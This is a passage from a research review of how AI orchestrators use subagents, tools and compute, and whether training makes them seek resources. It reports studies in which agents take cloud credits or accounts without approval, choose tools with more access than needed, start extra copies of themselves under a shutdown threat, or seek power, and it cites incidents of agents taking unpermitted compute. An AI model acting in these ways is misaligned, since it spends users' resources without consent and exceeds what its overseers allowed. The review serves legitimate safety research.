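Simply asking for economy had done little. In a pilot study on 300 HLE questions, the prompted models kept to their favourites even though Su and colleagues instructed them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98%. Su and colleagues interpret these habits as two biases, one towards the strongest model available and the other towards close relatives of the orchestrator. (The introduction and the appendix attach the two labels to opposite models.)

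It is unclear how much of the large saving came from the cost penalty, because Su and colleagues report no training run with the cost weight at zero. Tool use can also fall under a success-only reward, as it did on chart questions. Training on outcomes alone might have taught Qwen3-8B that GPT-5 was often unnecessary, or it might have further increased the calls to GPT-5.

After training, Orchestrator-8B was tested with a price list it had not seen before. Its average cost fell by 18%, from 9.2 to 7.5 cents, and its scores barely changed. The prompted models' costs fell by less than 10%. Orchestrator-8B may have saved more because it switched to tools that had become cheaper, or because the new list happened to lower the prices of the models it already used. Counting its calls to each tool under both price lists would distinguish the two explanations, but the published results give only total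 cost.

### Running the alternatives

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate run without the cost penalty. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, called a milestone, then writes a plan that divides the milestone into subtasks and assigns each to a subagent. During training, the algorithm returns to one of these decisions, keeps everything before it, samples a different decision and runs the rest of the task again. With the published settings, two initial rollouts can produce up to 16 more.

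This provides some of the comparisons that Zhang finds missing from ordinary rollouts, but the branches are different whole plans, not the same plan with and without one subagent.

Each decision gets a cost reward equal to the average cost of its alternatives minus its own cost, all divided by the standard deviation of those costs. Liu and colleagues normalize the rewards for performance, cost and well-formed plans separately, then add them with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. In the example with four correct rollouts, a weight of 0.1 would reduce the cost signal from ±1.34 to about ±0.13. The same reduction would apply to four failed rollouts, so low-cost failures would still be encouraged, but only a tenth as strongly.

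The table compares the full method with three altered versions. Token counts are in thousands and cover the subagents' output, with the more expensive subagent's tokens counted double. The household and shopping tasks run in simulated environments.

| Version | Maths: score | Maths: tokens | Household and shopping: score | Household and shopping: tokens | Research: score | Research: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
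| Full method | 52.3 | 6.2 | 66.5 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 | 11.3 | 65.1 | 5.7 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Rewards added before normalizing | 50.5 | 7.2 | 64.5 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Independent rollouts instead of branches | 48.8 | 7.8 | 62.3 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Without the cost reward, the subagents wrote 24 to 82% more and the scores were slightly lower. If the extra writing had helped, the scores should have been higher. This is the clearest sign in these studies that an orchestrator trained without a cost reward wastes resources. But the comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show whether the one without the reward learned to use more or just never learned to use less.

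The extra spending is more striking because the orchestrator's prompt calls for the smallest set of subtasks and the cheapest model that can do each one. Liu and colleagues changed only the reward, so these instructions were presumably still in place without the cost reward.

Adding the rewards together before normalizing kept most of the savings but lowered scores below those of the version with no cost reward. One would expect this if GRPO's division by the standard deviation had made a modest cost term too strong. A drop in success after adding a penalty to a GRPO reward is therefore weak evidence that the lost calls were useful, because the penalty may have been much stronger than its nominal size.

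Poor planning can waste as many tokens as leaving out the cost reward. When Liu and colleagues removed milestones and made the orchestrator plan the whole task at once, token use rose by 27 to 85% and scores fell by 4 to 6 points, even though the cost reward was still in place. An orchestrator with no tendency to accumulate resources may still use more than it needs because it cannot tell in advance which subtasks will matter.

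The price difference pushed the orchestrator towards the cheaper subagent on only some tasks. Over training, the cheaper subagent's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics test and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, but fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks. In the published configuration, both subagents are the same 7-billion-parameter model, but the expensive one can handle twice as much text at once. That extra capacity plausibly matters in a long household task, and the orchestrator seems to have learned to pay for it there while using the cheaper subagent more on the other tests.

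Liu and colleagues also gave the trained orchestrator a third subagent, larger and more expensive than the other two, without retraining it. Average scores rose by about 2 to 3 points in each group of tasks. Weighted token use rose by about 9% on mathematics and hardly changed on the other tasks. An orchestrator that defaulted to the strongest subagent would have used far more. The new setup also changed how much text the original subagents could handle, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding the third.

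### Paying for parallel calls and charging for cost

Some rewards push spending in both directions. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that can make up to four calls at once, to tools or to subagents. Its reward is the sum of four parts, each worth at most 1:

R = R_task + R_format + R_diversity + R_efficiency

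Half of the diversity reward requires an average of at least 1.25 calls per round, and the other half requires at least three different tools. Half of the efficiency reward depends on text length and half on tool costs, which Yuan and colleagues measure in units. A rollout earns the full tool-cost component up to a budget of 8 units, after which the component falls linearly to zero at 16 units. The length component works the same way, with a budget of 12,288 tokens.

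A rollout earns the last three parts whether its answer is right or wrong, which leads to some odd comparisons.

| Rollout | Task | Format | Diversity | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, parallel calls to three tools, within both budgets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct, same pattern, at twice the tool budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct, answers directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
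| Wrong, parallel calls to three tools, within both budgets | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A wrong answer with the approved pattern of calls gets the same reward as a correct answer with no calls. The reward therefore encourages unnecessary parallel calls up to the budget and discourages calls beyond it. After training, ParaManager spread its calls much more evenly over the available tools than the untrained model did. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the needs of the subtasks, but a bonus for using three tools would produce a similar spread.

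On mathematics tests, ParaManager used an average of 55,063 tokens per problem, more than twice the length at which the length reward reaches zero. The length reward therefore probably counts the orchestrator's own rollout and leaves out most of what its subagents write. If so, the subagents' text affects the overall reward only through the tool-cost units.

Early in training, both parts of the efficiency reward fell quickly as the orchestrator made more calls and wrote more. They later recovered and levelled off. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as exploration followed by the removal of unnecessary calls. An efficiency reward does not necessarily reduce calls and output from the start, because an orchestrator may first learn what its tools are good for and only then learn which calls it can drop.

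When reinforcement learning began without a supervised stage, the model instead stopped using tools and went back to answering in a single turn. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to malformed calls, which rarely returned anything useful. The reward probably added to the problem, because a direct answer keeps the full efficiency reward, while a clumsy attempt to delegate can lose some of it. Penalising tool calls before a model has learned to make them well may teach it to avoid tools altogether, and an unpractised orchestrator may revert to working alone for the same reason.

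Parallel calls made ParaManager more accurate and faster. It got 82.3% of problems right, compared with 76.5% for a version restricted to one call at a time. The restricted version used 46,801 tokens per problem. ParaManager used 18% more but finished in 20% less time. Yuan and colleagues also tested Puppeteer, a 2025 system in which a trained central model decides which agent acts next. Its efficiency reward partly inspired ParaManager's. With ParaManager's tools, Puppeteer used 45,932 tokens per problem and got 74.2% right. These comparisons suggest that some of the extra tokens ParaManager used were useful. They cannot show what the efficiency reward contributed, because all of the systems differ in other ways.

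### Charging only for unnecessary calls

A uniform penalty applies equally to a search that finds the answer and one that repeats what the model already knows. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to penalize only the second kind. They first deliberately trained a bad habit into Qwen2.5-7B, which had access to a search engine and a Python interpreter, using 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one type, such as a label resembling a web index entry on the factual questions. The reward depended only on the final answer.

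The model learned to search when it saw the label, even on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, its search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. The label didn't change the problems, so it can't have made searching more useful. The effect was smaller when the cue was less consistently paired with factual questions in training. A different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the search rate on harder problems by 21.7 percentage points when it always accompanied factual questions, by about 12 points when it did so 80 or 90% of the time, and by almost nothing at 70% or below.

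Attaching labels that suggested code to the mathematics problems led to little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the model improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at mathematics, so it had fewer successful methods in mathematics to associate with the label. If that explanation is right, an orchestrator could pick up more habits of unnecessary tool use as it becomes more capable. Each condition had only one training run, so the pattern needs replication.

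To fix this, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read the question and each tool call and decided whether a competent model could answer without the tool. Each call it judged unnecessary lowered the reward by 0.5, whether or not the final answer was right. Two such calls cancelled the reward for a correct answer, and a correct rollout with three scored below a wrong one that made no calls.

The search rate on labelled GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, while accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%, so the model clearly did not need those searches. But Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effects only on mathematics, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. To show that the model had become selective, they would need to show that it still searched on factual questions it could not answer from memory. It may not have, because a judge that applies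 the standard of a more capable model may label a search unnecessary even when a 7-billion-parameter model needs it.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, use the model's own results to decide which calls are unnecessary. Among the 16 rollouts for each question, at least two must work without tools. The reward of rollout i is then

R̃ᵢ = [d + (1 − d) · exp(−β(cᵢ − c_min))] · Rᵢ

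where Rᵢ is the original reward, d the share of rollouts that failed, cᵢ the number of calls, c_min the fewest calls in any correct rollout, and β the strength of the penalty. Rollouts without calls pay nothing. Suppose β is 0.2 and a correct rollout makes two calls more than the minimum. If 15 of the 16 rollouts succeed, it loses about 31% of its reward. If only two succeed, it loses about 4%.

Chen and colleagues designed this as an alternative to uniform penalties, citing OTC, a 2025 method that penalizes tool calls, as an example. They argue that a strong penalty can suppress useful exploration when only a few rollouts succeed. A uniform penalty would presumably do the most harm early in training, when most questions are hard for the model. Their main comparisons don't include OTC, so the results support the new method more than the criticism of OTC.

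Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method reduced calls mainly on questions that require searching. On four tests of such questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls per question fell from 2.87 to 2.08, while its average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but its calls did not fall (0.96 with GRPO and 0.99 with the method). The method also gives extra weight to tokens the model was unsure about, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement in scores.

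The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% of GSM8K mathematics problems without tools. After training with the penalty, it solved 92.0% and made about one call per problem. Most of those calls must have been unnecessary, and a penalty aimed at easy questions should have removed them. One possible reason they remained is that the tool-free rollouts came from a prompt that forbade tools. The model may have learned to do without tools when told to, but kept making one call when the prompt allowed it.

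### What a response to price can show

If a penalty on resource use makes a model use fewer resources and its success rate holds up, the task did not require the extra resources, at least for a model trained to manage without them. But an agent that uses resources as means to its goals also has a reason to use less of them when their use is penalized, just as it has a reason to budget carefully under a hard cap. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the model never valued resources in the way instrumental convergence describes.

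The toy model, with a 0.5 chance of success per subagent, illustrates the difficulty with two orchestrators. One values only the present task. The other also values each subagent at 0.02 for what it might do later, a simple form of resource seeking. The table shows how many subagents each would choose.

| Price per subagent | Cares only about the task | Also values subagents for later |
|---|---|---|
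| 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 7 | As many as it can get |
| 0 | As many as it can get | As many as it can get |

Both orchestrators use far fewer subagents when the penalty rises from 0.005 to 0.05, and at the higher penalty they differ by only one subagent, so the reduction alone does not distinguish them. They also behave alike when there is no penalty. They differ most when the penalty is small but not zero, because an orchestrator that pursues only the task then stops adding subagents once another would contribute almost nothing.

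GRPO makes that condition hard to create in training, because it enlarges small penalties whenever all the rollouts in a group succeed. It would be easier to give a trained orchestrator different prices in its instructions and measure how its use of subagents, compute and tool calls changes. This works only if the model has learned in training to respond to stated prices, and Su and colleagues varied prices across training examples to teach this.

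A shift towards resources that training does not penalise or limit would also be informative, because habit alone would not produce it. But the orchestrator could still be pursuing only its current task. For example, Moonshot's limit on critical steps restricts only delay, so an orchestrator that responds by using more parallel subagents is doing what its reward favours. The shift would point to resource seeking only if the added resources outlasted the task or did not help with it.

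Su and colleagues' call counts come closest to showing such a shift. The prompted Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 web searches and 0.8 searches of a local index per task, while the trained orchestrator averaged 0.7 and 1.8. Local searches presumably cost less, so the orchestrator seems to have simply switched to a cheaper tool, and the reward also penalizes the time those searches take. Liu and colleagues penalize the text that subagents write, but not the text they read or the orchestrator's own text. Their token counts leave out the same items, so token use could have shifted there without being counted. However, their system finished faster than the others they tested, which limits how large such a shift could have been.

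The evidence on what happens without a penalty comes from separately trained models. Liu and colleagues found that these models used more resources with no gain in success, and Yang and colleagues found searches that served no purpose. In Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the unpenalized models also made more calls, some of which may have helped on the hardest problems. These comparisons show how models behave when training doesn't discourage resource use, but not whether an orchestrator that has learned to use fewer resources would start using more again if it was told that the penalty no longer applied.

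*ToolOrchestra* already has most of what such a test needs, because its preference weights can describe a user who cares only about accuracy, not cost. Su and colleagues report how well the orchestrator satisfies users' preferences overall, but not how its calls differ between users who care about cost and users who don't. Comparing its calls for both kinds of user on the same questions, with several cost weights close to zero, would show whether it stops making calls when they no longer help.

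## Experiments that look for resource seeking directly

Penalising an orchestrator for its calls can reveal waste, but not whether it would keep resources for later if it could. Several studies have looked for this more directly by giving a model an opportunity to gain power or resources and recording what it does. The results are hard to interpret if the prompt suggests the behaviour or the resource helps with the task. Most of the studies compare models that have already been trained, and none involves training an orchestrator.

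### Written scenarios

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model writes what it would do, and another model judges the reply. No category is about acquiring money or compute, so the benchmark measures resource seeking only indirectly, mainly through hacking and copying. Comparing finished models' scores can't establish whether reinforcement learning is responsible for a difference, because the models also differ in size, data and earlier training.

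*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided that problem by testing one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model first imitated examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. GPT-4o judged 25.0% of the model's replies instrumental after the imitation stage and 38.2% after the training on answer pairs. The share peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

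Rewarding correct answers therefore did not steadily increase instrumental replies. The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the replies at that point. The overall fall is better supported, because 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental replies between imitation and the end of training and only three started. But the researchers cut replies off at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write far more. If OLMo's reasoning grew longer during training, the limit would have removed more of its plans from later in training. The experiment also had no comparison run with a different reward, so the reward may not have caused the fall.

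By contrast, a related tendency grew stronger in a different model. Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as reinforcement learning went on.

Some InstrumentalEval prompts also invite the behaviour they test for. One asks an agent organising a climate conference how it would handle sceptics, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured the effect of such wording. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental replies in 81.7% of scenarios when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it to avoid disruption and keep control of the resources it needed, and in 2.8% when the addition forbade such behaviour.

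The experiment had no neutral version, so it does not show what the model does by default. The score of the equivalent model without instruction training changed less, from 60.0% to 25.4%, which suggests that the scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A trained orchestrator's score on InstrumentalEval would have the same weakness.

### Games that reward ambition

MACHIAVELLI, an older benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures something closer to a resource. It contains 134 text-based games, with labels for how each choice affects the agent's money, physical power, social influence and other people's well-being. Researchers have used it to compare agents trained with different rewards. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the 2023 study on ten of the games. The table gives power and money on a scale where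 an agent that chooses at random scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | Power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward | 29.7 | 164 | 151 |
| Trained on game reward, with a penalty for harmful choices | 27.7 | 106 | 113 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, prompted | 12.8 | 101 | 103 |

Training on game reward alone raised power by 64%. Penalising choices that a classifier labelled immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking removed about nine tenths of the extra power but only about a ninth of the extra points, so the agent trained on reward alone could have scored nearly as well with much less power. However, as with the cost penalties, the penalised agent may have learned other ways to score.

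The trained agents were small networks that learned the value of each choice by playing the games, not language models that plan in text. The games are also stories, whose writers may have rewarded ambition more often than a research task would. The prompted language model gained almost no extra power, but it also scored barely more points than random choices did, so its result is weak evidence of restraint.

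### Copies of the agent

Another copy of the agent is the resource most like a subagent. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) told 21 models that they were running as a service on a cluster of machines and had to keep their workload at a healthy level. The prompt did not mention copying, but starting copies was an ordinary way to relieve an overload. The task apparently required two copies, and a trial counted as overuse if the agent started more.

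The researchers also told some models not to consume cluster resources, and then added a threat to shut down and replace an agent that failed. The table gives the average number of new copies per trial and, in brackets, the share of trials that counted as overuse.

| Model | Standard task | Cluster resources forbidden | Forbidden, with shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 4.4 (100%) | 3.5 (70%) | 3.2 (70%) |
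| o4-mini | 3.2 (60%) | 0.2 (0%) | 1.0 (20%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 (0%) | 2.0 (0%) | 1.7 (0%) |

Each model had ten trials per condition, so the rise in o4-mini's overuse under threat comes from two trials. Averages can also hide rare extremes. On the standard task, GPT-4o overused copies in one trial but started 38 copies across all ten. If overuse meant starting more than two copies, it must have started at least 20 in that trial.

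The extra copies look at least as much like a precaution as like resource seeking. The agent could not be sure that the load would stay low, and starting five copies took no more effort than starting three. The prompt set no penalty for extra copies, and the task was complete once the load was healthy. Thinking also reduced overuse in Qwen3-32B from 100% to 80%, which would be consistent with better judgement about when to stop.

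Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying when the prompt forbade using cluster resources, but their figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 still started two copies per trial. It took resources it had no permission to use, though no more than the task required. A model can do this without any interest in using the resources later.

In another scenario, the agent had to keep its service available while an outside process reduced the number of running copies. The agent succeeded only if it created a separate deployment that the process could not reach. Because the task required copying, copying doesn't show whether the agent was trying to preserve itself or only to complete the task.

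### More permission than the task needs

Agents can also use more access than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 scenarios with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three gave more access than necessary. The simulated environment could return temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, when a model called one of the three lower-access tools. A model failed if it used a higher-access tool before trying all three lower-access tools.

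Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did it in 65%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a high-access tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one lower-access tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Doubt about whether the remaining tool would work could produce that pattern, but a general preference for power would not.

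The failure rate also varied with the type of access the stronger tools gave. Averaged over the 11 models, it was 38% for administrator-like authority, 34% for bypassing safety checks, 29% for longer-lasting access and 16% for reaching more users or systems. A model collecting resources for later should especially favor lasting, wide access, yet those two types had the lowest failure rates. The comparison is indirect, though, because models never chose between these types within a scenario.

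Some models may pay too little attention to how much access each tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models, adding each tool's level of access and cost to its description. This reduced the use of unnecessary access by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant details in the same format did not. For most models, the added information mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool until they had tried the standard ones, which again points to uncertainty.

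### Taking credits that belong to someone else

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether an agent's behaviour changes when a forbidden action stops being useful. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent short of cloud credits could take them from another team without the required approval. In another, it could use an account that was not its own to run a job on a graphics processor. The prompts did not suggest the shortcuts, and the scoring depended mainly on the final state of the system rather than on a judge's reading of the model's motives.

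The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The rate was 1.9% when the official procedure was open and the shortcut was forbidden, and it rose to 17.6% when the procedure could not complete the task. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

Two further conditions come close to a test of resource seeking. The instructions permitted the shortcut in both, and agents used it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5%, or one run in 210, when it didn't. An agent seeking spare credits for later could have taken them in either condition. But these rates combine all seven tasks, some of which involved shutdown controls instead of credits, and the agents had no later task in which to spend what they took.

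The amounts taken also suggest that agents were trying to solve the immediate problem. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the permitted remedies, and it took exactly 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5 reached the same point, reported the shortfall and stopped. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, agents took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A policy reminder reduced that to four runs, as did giving agents an approved way to report that they were stuck.

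In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models administered a Linux computer through ten tasks in a row, within one conversation, and could see the names of all ten from the start. An agent could store a tool or keep access during one task and use it in the next. An AI judge looked for behaviour that the task did not require, including hoarding resources and diverting computing power from other programs.

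The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks, so the true figure could be higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, partly because it started on later tasks before anyone asked it to. Azarm and colleagues think these early starts were often hallucinations. A threat of termination on its own did not increase power-seeking.

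Resource acquisition appeared in about 0.9% of tasks, but this figure is less reliable than the overall power-seeking rate. GPT-5-mini scored 3.7% for resource acquisition but only 0.8% for power-seeking as a whole, presumably because different judges produced the two scores. The low rates are some evidence against widespread hoarding by these models, though the evidence would be stronger if the tasks had offered something clearly worth keeping.

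### An experiment on trained orchestrators

A better test would train several orchestrators from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks, tools and frozen subagents, but with different rewards. One reward would depend only on success, another would subtract a penalty for each subagent, and a third would add a bonus for spawning. Testing the original checkpoint would show which habits were present before this training. The training algorithm should not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, since that can give a tiny penalty the effect of a large one.

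The success-only and priced orchestrators should each have two versions. One would train on separate tasks, and the other on series of tasks with a shared account, where credits left over from one task remain available for the next. The shared account matters because training on separate tasks never rewards saving. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives agents one visible budget for several problems, and the account could follow that design. Including the orchestrator trained with a spawning bonus, this makes five types of training run. Each should be repeated at least three times because an orchestrator can develop a habit by chance in a single run.

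After training, all the orchestrators would take the same tests. Some tasks should be ones they can reliably solve without subagents. Half of these should come with a dependable way to check the answer, which would show whether the orchestrators were spawning subagents to guard against wrong answers. The instructions should not mention saving resources or gaining power.

An experiment could let the orchestrator claim extra credits once it has a confirmed answer, when they are useless for the task. The credits would expire at the end of the task in half of the episodes and carry over in the other half. Some should be free to take and others reserved for another user. Claiming free credits for later may be harmless planning, but taking reserved ones would be the behaviour that worries safety researchers.

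Another test would offer a resource that never appeared in training, such as a month's access to a new computing cluster. It would also offer an equally unfamiliar but useless item as a control, since an orchestrator that takes both may just be trying whatever is on offer.

Finally, researchers should restart tasks from just before the orchestrator spawns a subagent, then run them both with and without it. They would need to pool results from many similar decisions, because testing every subagent separately would take too much compute.

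The table sets out what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Condition | Habit | Paid-for spawning | Insurance | Resource seeking | Does published work cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with and without a price | Use stays near its starting level without a price | Use is high only with the bonus | A price reduces use most where answers are easy to check | A price shifts use towards free resources | Partly: Liu and colleagues compared subagents' output, not their number |
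| One agent can solve the task and check the answer | Spawns anyway | Spawns anyway | Spawns few or none | Spawns extra only if subagents remain available later | Partly: Sun and colleagues tested tool calls on easy tasks |
| Spare credits carry over instead of expiring | No difference | No difference | No difference | Claims more | No: Azarm and colleagues included later tasks but did not vary this |
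| A new resource has no use in the present task | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Takes it if it could be useful later | Partly: Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues offered useless shortcuts to finished models |
| Extra subagents removed and the task rerun | Success unchanged | Success unchanged | Success falls where the answer was uncertain | Present success unchanged, later success may fall | No: Liu and colleagues compared whole plans |

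Comparing credits that expire with credits that carry over most clearly distinguishes resource seeking from the other three explanations, because none of those gives the orchestrator a reason to respond to the expiry date. The result is harder to interpret for orchestrators trained on series of tasks. Their training will have rewarded them for saving familiar credits, so continued saving would show only that the training worked. Taking the unfamiliar resource, or credits reserved for someone else, would show that the tendency had spread beyond what training rewarded.

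If only the orchestrators trained on series of tasks did this, the likely cause would be the chance to carry resources forward, and a success-only reward on separate tasks would be much less of a concern. If the orchestrators trained on separate tasks also did it, but the original checkpoint did not, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the worrying form of the thesis. Using a 4-billion-parameter model, like the one in WideSeek-R1, would keep the 15 training runs affordable. But a model that small may not plan far enough ahead to learn that spare credits are useful, so a negative result would need to be repeated with a larger model.

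## Spending and resource taking in deployed and frontier systems

No one has run such an experiment yet, so most of the evidence about large orchestrators comes from their developers. Anthropic's guides describe models that delegate too much, and two incident reports describe agents that took computing power or access nobody had given them. These problems differ because a user who sets a budget has agreed to pay up to that limit, even if some subagents turn out to be useless, whereas nobody agreed to what the agents took in the two incidents. Taking it without permission would be serious even if it had cost very little.

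### Waste in Anthropic's research system

The early research system that spawned 50 subagents for simple queries also wasted effort after spawning them. Anthropic's engineers saw agents keep working when they already had enough results and keep searching for sources that did not exist. Vague assignments led subagents to duplicate work. When three were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while the other two both investigated 2025 supply chains.

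Only some of this is useless spending caused by not knowing when to stop. The duplicated research came from poor planning. The search for a nonexistent source resembles the toy model's hopeless task, where the best number of subagents is zero, but an agent can't easily tell that a source doesn't exist.

Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves, and says its numerical rules help keep them from putting too much effort into simple queries. When Su and colleagues told prompted models to keep costs low, the models mostly behaved as before. Anthropic's rules may work better because they include numbers, which a model that misjudges effort can follow more easily than a general request to economise. This fits misjudgement better than a drive to acquire subagents, but Anthropic gives no subagent counts from before and after it added the rules.

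The engineers also increased resource use on purpose. They had the orchestrator start three to five subagents at once and had each subagent use at least three tools in parallel, which cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Some of the system's fifteenfold token use therefore went toward making answers faster and more thorough.

Anthropic says that multi-agent systems make economic sense only when the task is valuable enough to pay for the better performance. If a chat cost 2 cents and every token had the same price, then at Anthropic's ratios a single agent would cost about 8 cents and a multi-agent system about 30. The multi-agent system would make economic sense only if its answer was worth at least 22 cents more to the user than the single agent's. A better model can also help more than extra tokens. Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling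 the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Claude models that delegate more or less

Anthropic now tells developers which models delegate too readily. The table draws on Anthropic's guide to its current models, *Prompting best practices*, and on two separate guides, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* and *Prompting Claude Opus 5*.

| Model | Default behaviour, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's advice |
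|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strong tendency to use subagents, for example to explore code when a direct text search would be faster | Say when subagents are and are not warranted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Tends to spawn fewer subagents, and favours reasoning over tool calls | Say when subagents are desirable, and raise the effort setting for more tool use |
| Claude Opus 5 | Delegates more readily than earlier models, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks | Reserve subagents for large, independent pieces of work, or cap their number |

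Delegation seems to have fallen between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and risen again with Opus 5. If more capable models always acquired more resources, we would expect a steady rise. But we cannot tell from the guides how Anthropic trained these models, and Anthropic may have discouraged delegation in one version and encouraged it in another. The sequence is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a success-only reward.

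Claude Code adds its own instruction about delegation when it runs Opus 5 with the standard system prompt, so the subagent use that users see reflects both that instruction and the model.

Instructions also cause some extra checking. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 checks its own work without being asked, so a prompt that tells it to verify its answer with a subagent makes it check too much. Anthropic says that removing such instructions saves tokens with no loss of quality, but gives no figures for the saving. If this claim holds up, the extra checks were useless by the definition used here, and a prompt written for an older model caused them.

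Developers can also change spending through an effort setting, from low to max. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 uses tools substantially more at higher levels in search and programming tasks. At low and medium effort, it keeps to what the user asked for. A model that used tools only from fixed habit should respond less to this setting. But a resource-seeking model could also learn to follow it, for the same reason it would respond to a price.

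A model that makes too few tool calls may skip a search that its answer depends on. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that at low effort the model calls search tools less often than its predecessor and answers from memory more often. For fast-changing subjects, Anthropic recommends raising the effort level or telling the model to verify names it only half recognizes.

### Does the extra delegation pay off?

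Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 spawn subagents improved its BrowseComp score by only 2.8% over its best single-agent runs. Kimi K2.5's subagents still gave a similar advantage on the same test, 3.5 points, once Moonshot let the single agent discard its history. A small gain can still justify the extra compute on a hard question, but it makes a strong default tendency to spawn subagents harder to justify on ordinary ones.

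The number of subagents is a poor measure of cost. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, told Claude Code to hand coding tasks to cheaper models running as subagents, to save the more expensive tokens of Claude Fable. Spawning more subagents lowers the bill if the cheaper models do the work well, but raises it if they fail and Fable has to redo the work. Willison reports no measured saving.

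Running time can also change without a change in cost. On coding tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 finished sooner on average when the lead agent could keep working while its subagents ran, but quality, token use and cost stayed about the same. The time saving came from better scheduling, although the lead agent still often waited for its subagents.

The user normally pays for the subagents, compute and tool calls an orchestrator uses. In Claude Code, a subagent's requests count towards Anthropic's usage limits just as the main conversation's do. Developers can cap how many subagents run at once, how deeply subagents can be nested, and how much a task can cost. These caps limit overspending, but a developer who sets them still doesn't know how many of the subagents were useful.

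Anthropic's guides describe tendencies but don't give the average number of subagents per task or the share that contributed nothing. An experiment could show whether the extra subagents help by running the same programming tasks under different subagent caps and comparing success and total cost.

### Kimi's ceiling of 300 subagents

Moonshot AI allows far more delegation than Anthropic's early rules did. Its help page *Agent Swarm* lists a maximum of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps per task for its orchestration product. Moonshot introduced the product with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, expanded it with K2.6 in April, and now runs it on Kimi K3.

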